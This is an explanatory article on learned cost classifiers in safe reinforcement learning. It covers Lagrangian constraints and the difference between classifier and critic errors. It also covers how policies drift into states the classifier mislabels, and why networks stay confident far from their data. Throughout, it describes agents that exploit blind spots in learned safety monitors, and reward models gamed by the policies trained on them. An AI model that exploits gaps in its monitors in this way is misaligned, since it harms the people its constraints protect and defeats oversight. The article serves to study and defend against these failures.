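# Blind spots of learned cost classifiers under policy optimization

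## What is a learned cost classifier, and how does an agent train against it?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. When some behaviour is dangerous, designers often add a second signal, called a cost, and require the agent to keep its total cost under a limit while it pursues reward. Engineers can sometimes write the cost as a rule, such as one unit for every collision. In other cases they train a model, called a learned cost classifier, on situations that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and use its output as the cost. An agent that optimizes against this classifier can settle into unsafe behaviour that the classifier marks as safe.

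Suppose a delivery robot earns more reward the faster it delivers its parcels. Nobody has a formula for danger on a pavement, so the designers ask people to label camera frames safe or unsafe and train a neural network, the learned cost classifier, on those labels. The robot then receives a penalty only when the network classifies the current frame as unsafe. If the robot squeezes between a parked van and a cyclist and the network outputs "safe", the robot gets its reward for arriving early without a penalty, and training makes the same manoeuvre more likely.

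### The constrained problem

A state, s, describes the situation at one moment: here the camera frame, and perhaps the robot's speed. An action, a, is what the agent does next. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Each step earns a reward r(s, a) and incurs a cost c(s, a). Researchers usually discount later steps: a factor γ, slightly below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 percent of its face value. The expected total reward of a policy is then

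R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where E is the average over everything that can happen when the agent follows π. The expected total cost, C(π), is the same expression with c in place of r. If c is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one, C(π) is a discounted count of unsafe steps. The standard statement of the task, which Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, also use, is the constrained Markov decision process: maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

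A bound on expected total cost is a fairly weak form of safety. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety requirements in three levels: constraints that hold at every step, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that the system only encourages. It puts a bound on expected total cost in the lowest level. A policy can enter a very dangerous state and still satisfy C(π) ≤ d if it does so rarely enough. If costs are never negative, only d = 0 rules out unsafe steps altogether.

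Most algorithms solve the problem by turning the limit into a price. In the Lagrangian form, which *SGPC* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, writes out for its own method, the task becomes

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π:  R(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

and training alternates between the two variables. With the penalty multiplier λ held still, the agent improves its policy as if each step paid r − λc. Then the algorithm adjusts the multiplier:

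λ ← max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d))

where η is a small step size. Say the limit is 5, λ is 1, η is 0.1, and the current policy incurs a total cost of 25. The multiplier rises to 3. A shortcut that earned 2 extra units of reward at the price of one unsafe step was worth taking before the update and is a loss after it. If the next policy incurs a cost of only 3, the multiplier slips to 2.8 and risk becomes a little cheaper again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls λ a "learned price of constraint violation".

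The Lagrange multiplier, which weights the cost penalty, lags behind the agent's violations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that its update behaves like integral control. Because it responds to the accumulated sum of past violations, it overshoots and oscillates, and the agent breaks the limit during training. According to Belouadah and colleagues, agents behave unsafely while the multiplier is small and become excessively cautious once it has grown large. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used set of simulated test tasks, warns that a low starting value delays the agent's exploration of safe policies. These problems arise even when the cost is correct, and neither the policy update nor the multiplier update checks whether it is.

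### Why designers learn the cost, and from what

For many tasks, nobody can write down the cost c. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of the gap a car should leave when merging onto a highway. The right gap depends on speed, traffic density and weather together, so a short gap that is fine in slow, dense traffic and good weather is unsafe at high speed in the rain. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, add that a driving cost would have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking, which people judge differently, and that computing it in a detailed simulator can take a lot of computation because it involves every vehicle and pedestrian in the scene. A hand-written cost also fails if its author forgets something. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024),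 in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, note that writing the cost for a navigation task requires knowing all the harmful objects in advance.

The most direct way to get labels is to have a person mark individual states, as with the robot's camera frames. These labels are easy to interpret but slow to produce. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) consider it intractable at scale to have experts label every step of an existing dataset.

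Labelling longer stretches of behaviour takes less work than labelling each step. Chirra and colleagues cut each trajectory (the record of one run) into segments, and an evaluator marks a segment unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. Every step then takes the label of its segment. This mislabels some safe steps as unsafe but never the reverse, so the method errs towards caution, provided that the labelled data cover every state. Gelo and colleagues use a single mark per run, at the point where a monitor stopped it. They train a sequence model to predict a run's total cost from the steps so far, and assign each step a cost equal to the jump in the prediction at that step. *OSIL* (2026) uses labels only for whole trajectories. Some are marked as non-preferred, and a model learns to give them a higher total cost than the others.

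When a person supervises an agent, their interventions can serve as labels. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours and block any action that would lead to a catastrophe. They recorded each state and action, along with whether the person had blocked it, and trained a network on these records. The network then blocked actions itself as well as triggering a penalty, but its labels have the form a cost classifier needs. Interventions can come well after the agent's behavior became unsafe. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) describe a robot that drifts off its path while the supervisor steps in only just before it hits a tree. It is then hard to tell which of the earlier steps were to blame, and other unsafe steps occur in runs where nobody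 intervened. A method that labels every step without an intervention as safe will learn to treat these unsafe steps as safe.

Constraints can also be learned from expert demonstrations, without labels. The survey by Liu and colleagues illustrates this with a grid world. The agent plans the shortest path to a goal, but the expert took a detour, so the algorithm infers that the region on the direct path is forbidden, and the agent plans again. This repeats until the agent's path matches the expert's. Many combinations of rewards and constraints could explain the same detour, so these methods need an assumption about the reward and usually treat it as known. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) likewise assumes observable rewards and unobserved costs. In the grid-world procedure, a region is marked as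 forbidden only after the agent's own path has entered it, so a hazard on a route the agent never tried stays unmarked.

Finally, a designer can compute the cost with a pretrained language model. In Lou and colleagues' system, a person writes the constraint in ordinary words, one language model condenses it, and a second converts both the condensed constraint and a text description of the agent's situation into vectors. If the two vectors are similar enough, the predicted cost is 1. Vision-language models, which place images and sentences in a common space, can score camera frames the same way, but a frame's similarity to a description of danger does not necessarily indicate danger. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, audited such a score in a simulated car race, on policies that had never trained against it. The score dropped about twenty steps before a contact,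 but the drop was clear when hazards were still far away and indistinguishable from zero when they were near. Rewriting the "safe" captions as their negations did not remove the drop. They conclude that the score mainly measures how closely the frame resembles the racetrack scene that all the captions share.

### The training loop

Whatever the labels, the procedure has much the same shape. For the delivery robot it runs as follows.

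1. Collect. The robot drives with its current policy, or a person drives it, and the designers store the frames and actions.
2. Label. People judge the stored material. The true cost c enters here, in the form of their judgments.
3. Fit. A network learns to output, for any state and action, an estimated probability that the pair is unsafe.
4. Threshold. The designers pick a cut-off and set the learned cost ĉ to 1 above it and 0 below it. Chirra and colleagues cut at one half. Saunders and colleagues wanted no catastrophe to slip through, and their recipe is to start with a very low cut-off and raise it until the agent is able to learn the game. Some methods skip this step and use the raw score as a graded cost.
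5. Optimize. The Lagrangian algorithm runs as before, with ĉ wherever c used to stand. The policy trains on r − λĉ, and the multiplier follows Ĉ(π) − d, where Ĉ(π) is the expected total of the predicted cost.

The true cost shapes the classifier only through a finite set of labelled examples, and fitting, thresholding and optimization never use it directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) explicitly restates the constrained problem with ĉ in place of the unknown c, and requires the learned constraint to be functionally equivalent to the true one. The fitting step aims for that equivalence, and the optimizer proceeds as if fitting had achieved it. Many of the same algorithms also train a cost critic, a separate model that estimates total future cost, and here the critic also learns from ĉ.

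People can keep labelling fresh data from each new policy, which corrects the classifier as the policy changes. Chirra and colleagues ask for labels whenever the agent produces trajectories unlike those already judged. If labelling stops after one round, the policy trains against a frozen classifier. Saunders and colleagues ended human oversight once the classifier performed well on held-out examples. They noted that this is not a standard classification task, because the mix of states and actions shifts as the agent learns, and suggested further rounds of human oversight as a remedy.

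Some systems with a learned danger signal also keep the true cost. In Tetteh and Fleming's racing work, *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), the vision-language score adds a second term to the multiplier update, next to the usual term for the simulator's own collision cost. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), the score likewise influences the multiplier, while the environment's cost still defines the constraint. A crash therefore raises the multiplier even if the score stays low. Simulators can provide the true cost without paid labelling. They also let researchers reintroduce it for the final evaluation, as Gelo and colleagues do when they test finished policies over 1,000 episodes against ground-truth safety labels. The designers of a robot that runs on real pavements have only the recorded accidents and any further labels they pay for.

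### Missed hazards and false alarms

A classifier with two outputs can make two kinds of error. A missed hazard is an unsafe state or action that it marks as safe, and a false alarm is a safe one that it marks as unsafe. Suppose the designers test the robot's network on 10,000 new labelled frames, of which 500 are unsafe (invented numbers, for illustration).

| | Network outputs "unsafe" | Network outputs "safe" | Total |
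|---|---|---|---|
| Frame is unsafe | 450 | 50 (missed hazards) | 500 |
| Frame is safe | 190 (false alarms) | 9,310 | 9,500 |

The network is right on 97.6 percent of frames and misses 50 hazards, 10 percent of the total. A lower cut-off would catch more of them but cause more false alarms. If the missed hazards are scattered across many kinds of scenes, the errors look like noise. If 40 of them show a low chain across the path, and the network catches hardly any frame with such a chain, it has a blind spot, a region of states in which it systematically misses hazards.

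The table counts frames in a test set, whereas the constraint counts steps that the robot takes. What connects them is the visitation distribution, which records how often a policy visits each state and action, with later steps discounted:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1 when a run has no fixed end. Expected total cost is then the average of c under ρ, divided by 1 − γ. For costs of 0 and 1 this gives a simple expression for the error in the total. Let M be the share of ρ that falls on missed hazards and F the share that falls on false alarms. Then

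C(π) = Ĉ(π) + (M − F) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a policy can have a predicted cost of 5 and a true cost of 12 if it spends 8 percent of its discounted time on missed hazards and 1 percent on false alarms. If the limit is 5, the algorithm accepts this policy because its predicted cost meets the limit. Missed hazards and false alarms can also cancel, so that predicted and true cost agree even though the classifier mislabels many individual steps.

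False alarms and missed hazards have opposite effects on the policy. At a false alarm, the agent receives r − λ instead of r, so it learns to avoid a safe place. False alarms also inflate the predicted total cost, which can keep the multiplier λ high and make the agent more cautious everywhere. At a missed hazard, the agent receives r instead of r − λ. Missed hazards also make the predicted total too low, so the multiplier falls or never rises, and the agent is penalized less even for entering hazards the network recognizes.

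Lou and colleagues offer some evidence of both effects. In certain tasks, their agent, which trained only on predicted costs, violated the constraints less often than agents that trained on the true cost. They suggest that the predictor may have made the policy more conservative by flagging some risky but permissible actions. For missed hazards, they report that extra training of the second language model raised recall, the share of real violations that the predictor catches, from 86.6 to 98.0 percent in one grid-world layout. They expect a policy trained on the better predictor to obey its constraints more closely, though that comparison measured only the predictions. Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the policy depends on the predictor. They replaced the second language model with a smaller, older kind of network, which predicted costs badly, and training on its predictions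 collapsed. The agent performed well when they kept that network but supplied the true cost.

False alarms are also easier for a designer to notice than missed hazards. A delivery robot that avoids a safe street because the classifier flags it will arrive late, prompting someone to investigate. If the robot instead learns to use a route with a hazard the classifier misses, it arrives early, and its training log shows high reward and a predicted cost within the limit.

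## How does a cost classifier differ from a cost critic?

When a trained robot does more harm than its cost limit allows, the fault may lie in the cost classifier or in the cost critic trained on the classifier's outputs. Either can underestimate the cost of a dangerous manoeuvre, but for different reasons, and fixing one does not fix the other.

### Cost now and cost to come

The classifier's output ĉ(s, a) estimates the cost of a single step, while the critic also covers everything that comes after. It estimates the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy π:

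Q_c(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

Let Q̂(s, a) be the critic's output, which may differ from this value. The value is defined for a particular policy. The same street corner has a low future cost if the robot slows down after it and a high one if the robot speeds up, so a person looking at one frame could not supply the right number. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about training. Supervised learning is enough to estimate a safety label for one step, but a model of future failure has to take later steps into account.

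A cost critic is usually trained with temporal-difference learning. After each step, the algorithm moves the critic's output Q̂(s, a) slightly towards a target, which is the cost just received plus the discounted critic output for the next state and action, ĉ(s, a) + γQ̂(s′, a′). Over many updates, the cost of a hazard spreads backwards to the states and actions that lead to it.

Algorithms of this type use the critic to decide which actions to encourage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the cost advantage of an action as its Q-value minus the policy's average for that state, so a positive advantage means the action is costlier than average. Many designs also use the critic's estimates to set the penalty multiplier λ. A critic that underestimates cost therefore hides the cost of particular actions and keeps λ small.

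### Splitting the error

Let Q_ĉ be the output of a perfect critic trained on the classifier's costs. The gap between the true future cost and the critic's output then splits in two:

Q_c − Q̂ = (Q_c − Q_ĉ) + (Q_ĉ − Q̂)

The first bracket is true cost minus predicted cost, which is the classifier's error summed with discounting over the policy's future steps. The second is predicted cost minus the critic's estimate, which is the critic's own error. Temporal-difference learning acts only on the second bracket, because its target does not include the true cost c.

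Suppose the delivery robot is about to take an action that leads it into a low chain across the path two steps later. The chain has a cost of 1, there are no other hazards, and γ is 0.9. The true future cost is 0.9² = 0.81.

If the classifier misses the chain, ĉ is 0 at every step and a perfect critic outputs 0. An engineer might check this critic with rollouts, running the policy again from the same starting point and adding up the discounted costs that the classifier assigns. The rollouts also give 0, so the critic passes the check even though the robot hits the chain. If instead the classifier recognizes the chain but the critic outputs only 0.3, the same rollouts return 0.81, which exposes the critic's error without anyone labelling a frame.

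| | True future cost | Rollouts scored by the classifier | Critic's output | Classifier's error | Critic's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier misses the chain, critic perfect | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Classifier correct, critic too low | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.51 |

The errors can also have opposite signs. A half-trained critic might happen to output 0.81 at this point although the classifier misses the chain, so the robot avoids the chain by luck. As further training makes the critic more accurate, its output moves towards 0 and the robot becomes less safe.

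Because the two models have different training targets, new experience can correct a critic if the classifier is right, but correcting the classifier requires new labels. Each time the robot drives into the chain, a correct classifier outputs a cost of 1, which raises the critic's target to 0.9 one step earlier and 0.81 two steps earlier. A classifier that misses the chain outputs 0 each time, which reinforces the critic's error. A record of the robot's fall counts as a label if somebody adds it to the classifier's training data and retrains the network.

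A critic needs experience from policies like the ones it will evaluate. *SGPC*, in a discussion that mainly concerns reward values, notes that critics trained mostly outside the set of safe policies, or near its edge, can be unreliable once the policy moves inside. Its remedy lets the policy spend more training time inside the set. A critic can also become unreliable when older experience is discarded. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes game-playing agents that received a large penalty for every catastrophe and learned to avoid them. Once the store of recent experience held no more catastrophes, the value estimates no longer reflected the penalty, and the agents returned to the behavior that caused them.

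### Telling the two faults apart

Engineers can separate classifier error from critic error by scoring the same rollouts twice, first with the classifier's costs and then with true costs from people or a simulator. A gap between the critic's output and the classifier's total is critic error, and a gap between the two totals is classifier error. The rollouts should come from the current policy, because a changed policy visits different states. Only the second score needs new labels, which may be why engineers are more likely to compute the first.

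In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured a critic's error by averaging the discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy and subtracting these reference values from the critic's estimates. Their environments supply the true costs without noise, so the test measures only the critic's error. If an engineer ran the same test with a learned cost classifier and used that classifier to score the episodes, the test would miss even a large blind spot in the classifier.

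The statistic used to test a critic matters, because a critic can rank situations correctly and still get their values wrong. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.773 between a safety critic's mean prediction and the discounted safety return that followed. Spearman correlation compares only rankings, which suits the paper's purpose of deciding which situations a robot should practise more. But a critic that predicted half of every true value would score a perfect 1, and a constrained algorithm using it would accept policies at twice the cost limit.

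Some systems keep the two models separate. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), a paper on robot safety filters, a binary classifier trained on safe and unsafe trajectories identifies failure states, and a value function estimates how safe the current state is given where the robot is heading.

The value function relies on a learned model of how the scene will change, and errors in that model can make it overconfident in unsafe regions. The method estimates those errors from live observations and uses the estimates to correct the value function. But if the classifier misidentified which states count as failures, the corrected value function would still contain that mistake.

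### What an underestimating critic looks like

Critics tend to err on the low side, and the reason has nothing to do with labels. Their targets contain their own noisy outputs, and the policy favours actions whose estimated cost is low. For a noise term ε that averages zero, Gao and colleagues write the effect as

E[ min over a′ of (Q_c(s′, a′) + ε) ] ≤ min over a′ of Q_c(s′, a′)

If two actions both have a true future cost of 5, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability, the lower estimate is 4 three times out of four and 6 otherwise. It averages 4.5, which is too low. This makes the target for the previous step too low as well, and the error spreads to earlier steps. Gao and colleagues found estimates well below the reference values throughout training, in several environments and for two constrained algorithms.

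In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) trained simulated robots to reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 10 per episode. They compared the cost critics' predictions with the costs recorded in evaluation runs. Early in training, the critics underestimated cost, and the policies exceeded the limit both while collecting data and in tests. With their own method, which pools the predictions of several critics, the bias shrank towards zero as training went on and the costs settled below the limit. They call underestimation "the major bottleneck" for tasks in which costs are rare. The critics' error could be detected by comparing their predictions with the recorded costs, and it shrank with more training. If a cost classifier had missed a hazard, its error would not have shown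 up in that comparison or shrunk with more training.

The standard remedies make the critic more pessimistic. In *COP-Q*, Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026) report that an algorithm with a single cost critic exceeded the limit on three of four simulated walking robots. Variants with conservative cost estimates produced safer policies but learned more slowly. Such estimates often come from training several critics and adding a margin that grows with their disagreement. This probably gives little protection against a hazard that the classifier misses and the robot visits often, because all the critics train on the same zero-cost labels and their estimates converge.

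The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose has a similar gap. It stores unsafe states in a memory and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. A state enters the memory only if its cost is above zero, so a hazard that a learned cost classifier misses would never be stored. They recognize that real costs may be noisy and suggest admitting states by expected cumulative cost instead. This evens out isolated errors, but it would not help where the classifier makes the same error every time.

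A critic can also have a fault that closely resembles a blind spot. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) consider a critic that estimates how many steps a robot needs to return to a stable position. The number is finite while recovery is possible and infinite after failure, but a neural network is a continuous function and cannot represent that jump. The critic therefore rates some unsafe states, just before a mistake, as safe. The researchers added a second critic, trained on a continuous measure of the distance to failure, whose target is the worst future value instead of a sum. Rollouts would expose the first critic's fault, since the failures themselves are recorded correctly.

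### Predictors of danger

Many systems use a model that combines features of both. It outputs a value between 0 and 1, like a classifier, but it predicts whether danger will follow, like a critic. The network that Saunders and colleagues trained on a supervisor's interventions is close to this type, because the supervisor blocked actions that would lead to a catastrophe.

Lipton and colleagues' fear model is a clear example. Whenever an episode ends in a catastrophe, such as a lost life in an Atari game, the last few states go into a "danger" store and the earlier ones into a "safe" store. A network trains on equal numbers of states from both, and the algorithm subtracts the network's output, times a fixed weight, from the reward target. The algorithm never empties the danger store, which addresses the forgetting described above.

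These labels depend on what the agent did next. Suppose a robot is three steps from a kerb. Under an early, clumsy policy it falls off, so that position goes into the danger store. A later policy turns away in time, and the same position goes into the safe store. If a still later policy learns to cut the corner from there, the safe labels are out of date and the model underestimates the danger. The labels also depend on how many steps before a catastrophe count as "just before". Lipton and colleagues found that if this number is too small, the model predicts danger only where catastrophe is already inevitable, and the penalty does not seem to help.

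They also prove that the loss in average return caused by an imperfect fear model vanishes as the number of training samples N grows. The proof averages the model's error over the states visited by the policy optimized against it, and bounds this average by a term proportional to 1/N. Such a bound requires training samples drawn from those same states, but the algorithm's samples come from the earlier policies that filled the two stores. The guarantee therefore does not directly cover cases where optimization leads the agent to new states.

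Srinivasan and colleagues train a safety critic to estimate the discounted probability of a future failure, such as a fall or a dropped object. Its estimates depend on the policy that collected its data. If the data include actions from a random policy at the start of training, even a cautious action looks unsafe, because reckless ones followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore collect the data with a filtered policy, in which the critic rejects any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold, so that the estimates hold for that policy. Falls and drops are easy to recognize, so the labels are sound and most of the remaining risk comes from errors in the critic's predictions of future failures.

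Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, go a step further and use such a prediction as the cost. They argue that nobody can easily certify a state and action as never leading to danger, so their network learns to tell pairs on unsafe trajectories from pairs drawn from all trajectories. Bayes' rule converts its output into a risk:

p(unsafe | s, a) = p(s, a | unsafe) p(unsafe) / p(s, a)

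Every term on the right depends on the policies that produced the data. Using the result as ĉ also changes the meaning of an episode's total cost. If an episode ends in a crash at step 10 and the predicted risk rises evenly from 0.1 to 1, the undiscounted total is 5.5 for one crash, so a cost limit set as a number of unsafe steps no longer applies.

Danger predictors therefore go out of date when the policy changes, as a critic does, and they also stay wrong about any kind of harm that nobody recorded as harm. Data from new runs fixes the first problem only if a person or sensor recognizes the bad outcomes.

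Error rates for such predictors need careful reading because papers define the terms differently. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares a safety critic with a dedicated fall predictor and uses "false positive" for an unsafe episode predicted as safe, which is a missed hazard. In tests where the robots were pushed off balance, the critic missed 8.0 percent of unsafe episodes on flat ground and 17.6 percent on uneven ground, while the fall predictor missed 16.8 and 24.8 percent. The critic also raised more false alarms, a tradeoff the paper defends where the risks are high.

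## Why can an accurate classifier be wrong about the states a policy visits?

A classifier's error rate is measured on the mix of situations in its test set, and a trained policy meets a different mix. The delivery robot's designers collected their camera frames while people or an early policy drove. The finished policy drives faster, tends to take other streets and may work in another district. Any of these changes can make the robot spend more of its time in situations where the classifier is wrong, even if nothing in training favours the classifier's mistakes. Optimization can also favour those mistakes, which increases that time further.

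### From an error rate to a hidden cost

Let q(s, a) be how often a state and action occur in the data that the designers sample and label, and let m be the share of that data that consists of missed hazards. This is a share of all examples. In the earlier table of 10,000 frames it is 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5 percent, although the network missed 10 percent of the hazards. Let K be the largest value of ρ(s, a)/q(s, a), the factor by which the policy visits a state and action more often than the data contain it. The share M of the policy's discounted time that falls on missed hazards is then

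M = Σ ρ(s, a) = Σ q(s, a) · [ρ(s, a)/q(s, a)] ≤ K Σ q(s, a) = K m

where every sum runs over the missed hazards. Each missed step hides a cost of 1, and M/(1 − γ) converts the share into a total, so

hidden cost ≤ K m / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. Suppose the classifier misses one region, which holds 0.1 percent of the training data, and makes no other errors.

| Policy's discounted time in the missed region | Ratio to training frequency | Hidden cost | Held-out accuracy |
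|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 20% | 200 | 20 | 99.9% |

If the cost limit is 5, the policy in the last row incurs four times that in hidden cost alone. Held-out accuracy is the same in every row because the held-out frames come from the same source as the training frames. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of learning from fixed datasets, Jiang and Xie (2025) start from the fact that, in ordinary classification, a fixed classifier's error on n fresh examples is close to its true error, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. This guarantee covers only the distribution that produced the examples, and policies generally differ from the ones that collected the data.

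Only the ratios inside the missed region matter, so a policy can move far from the data without harm if it moves to states the classifier labels correctly. If the region is absent from the data, q is zero there and the ratio is infinite. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a paper on learned rewards, calls a bound of this kind vacuous. The only remaining limit is the trivial one of 100, the cost of being unsafe at every step. The classifier may still be right about the absent region, but the test gives no evidence either way.

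Theorists call K a concentrability coefficient. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it for the best policy alone and notes that it is never below 1. A stricter version bounds the ratio for all policies at once. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this requires a dataset that adequately covers every state and action. Designers who label their data before training don't know which policy training will produce, so only the stricter version is sure to cover it.

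A ratio of 200 can arise even when the policy acts only moderately differently at each step. For example, the robot may have to turn right at ten junctions in a row to reach a courtyard. If the data-collecting policy turns right half the time, it gets there in about one run in 1,000. A policy that turns right 90 percent of the time gets there in 35 percent of runs. Each right turn is 1.8 times as likely under the second policy, so reaching the courtyard is about 357 times as likely. Jiang and Xie show the same growth in their analysis of reweighted data, where the worst-case ratio for a whole run is the single-step ratio raised to the power of the run's length.

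*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a study of flawed reward functions, gives an example from a simulator of diabetes patients. A policy only a little more likely than the reference policy to give slightly less insulin produced glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

### Where missed regions come from

The most basic cause is **missing coverage**, meaning that no labelled example resembles the state. Robots spend most of their time in safe regions, so examples that violate safety are hard to collect, as *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) notes. Covering a hazard usually means entering, simulating or staging it. More data of the same kind help little. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves this for learned rewards with a small example. All but one of n comparisons are between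 the same two poor actions. The remaining comparison is between one of them and a better action, and it gives the wrong result more than a quarter of the time. A policy that maximizes the best-fitting reward can then pick a poor action, and its expected loss stays above 0.1 even when n is very large. A method that lowers poorly supported estimates avoids the error. For a cost classifier, the counterpart would be to add cost where labels are sparse.

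**Too few unsafe examples** can make a classifier miss hazards even when every kind of hazard appears in the data. In the table of 10,000 frames, a network that always outputs "safe" would be right 95 percent of the time. Ordinary training minimizes average error, so a rare hazard has little effect on what the network learns. *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (2026), on monitors for drones and other machines, notes that a predictor with high overall accuracy can still miss critical unsafe states. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes the same problem for a network that predicts whether a walking robot could stop safely. Nearly all states sampled evenly from normal operation lead to successful stops, so they give little information about the boundary between states where the robot can stop safely and states where it can't.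 The paper's method therefore weights errors on the rare class more heavily and alternates between training the monitor and sampling more states near that boundary.

If one type of hazard makes up 1 percent of unsafe situations, a set of 100 unsafe examples has a 37 percent chance of containing no example of it. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses 100 unsafe samples and has a language model write the cost function from a description of the task. In one task, the researchers sent back a draft that flagged 40 percent of safe samples and asked for one that flagged between 10 and 30 percent. Although they accept many false alarms, they caution that such a function may still misclassify some of the 100 unsafe samples.

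Covering more states does not correct **wrong labels**. If black ice looks like wet tarmac in a camera frame, people will label icy frames safe, and a network that reproduces their labels perfectly will miss the ice every time. The bound still holds if m counts errors against the true cost, but the designers measure m against labels from the same people, so they will measure zero. To find the ice, they would need labels from another source, such as a wheel-slip sensor or accident records. Even a bias that more data would eventually correct can slow learning. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) analyses rewards learned from human ratings and finds that annotator bias can slow the policy's improvement as data accumulate, even when the data cover every state and action evenly.

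The last cause is a **feature that predicts danger only in the training data**. Suppose every chain in the robot's training frames hangs between two bright bollards. A network that detects bollards will score as well on held-out frames as one that detects chains, but it will miss a chain between two trees. This can happen even when the labels are correct and the data contain plenty of chains, because the chains always appear in the same surroundings.

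The best measurements of this come from learned rewards. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of simulated robot runs, with labels computed from a known true reward. In three tasks the models agreed with 93 to 98 percent of held-out comparisons. Policies trained on the learned rewards did far worse than policies trained on the true one:

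| Task | Held-out accuracy of the learned reward | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most training runs brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between their positions. The two rewards agree in front of the face. Behind the head, the signed difference becomes more negative as the spoon moves away, so the learned reward keeps rising, which led the robot to move the spoon past the patient's face. This policy also got a higher learned reward than the successful one, which rules out poor policy training as the explanation.

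When Tien and colleagues removed inputs that had no bearing on the true reward, such as joint angles in the reaching task, performance improved drastically. Across their experiments, validation error was not strongly correlated with the resulting policy's performance, and in some cases a more accurate model gave a worse policy. Noise in the preferences made the problem worse. Because these policies were optimized against the learned reward, their success rates reflect both the misleading feature and the optimization, while the high held-out accuracy comes from the data alone.

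### Confidence far from the data

A network can give a confident output in an unfamiliar state, so a designer cannot rely on uncertainty to signal danger. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that this happens far from the training data in ReLU networks, a common type built from units that output max(0, t) for an input t. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and its output scores are linear functions of the input within each one. As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the point αx eventually stays in one region. From there, the gap between the two classes' scores grows linearly with α, so the probability of the higher-scoring class tends to 1.

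Suppose, for example, that people drove the robot fast only on open paths, never above 2 metres per second, and the network learned that the log-odds of danger are 1 − 2v at speed v. At 2 metres per second, the predicted probability of danger is 4.7 percent. At 5 metres per second, a speed with no labelled data, it is about 0.01 percent. The predicted probability keeps falling as the speed rises further above the range in the data.

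The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU units, and max or average pooling. It applies to almost every direction x, under a mild condition that no two classes share identical weights in any region. It does not determine which class receives the high confidence, so the confident answer far away may be "unsafe". It also does not directly apply to camera images, because their pixel values are bounded. To test such images, Hein and colleagues scaled random noise until image classifiers were 99.9 percent confident, then brought the result back into the valid pixel range. Normally trained networks still gave more than 95 percent confidence to between 98.7 and 99.9 percent of these images. The effect was weaker on less artificial inputs. A network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 80 percent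 on pictures of house numbers, compared with 95 percent on its own test set.

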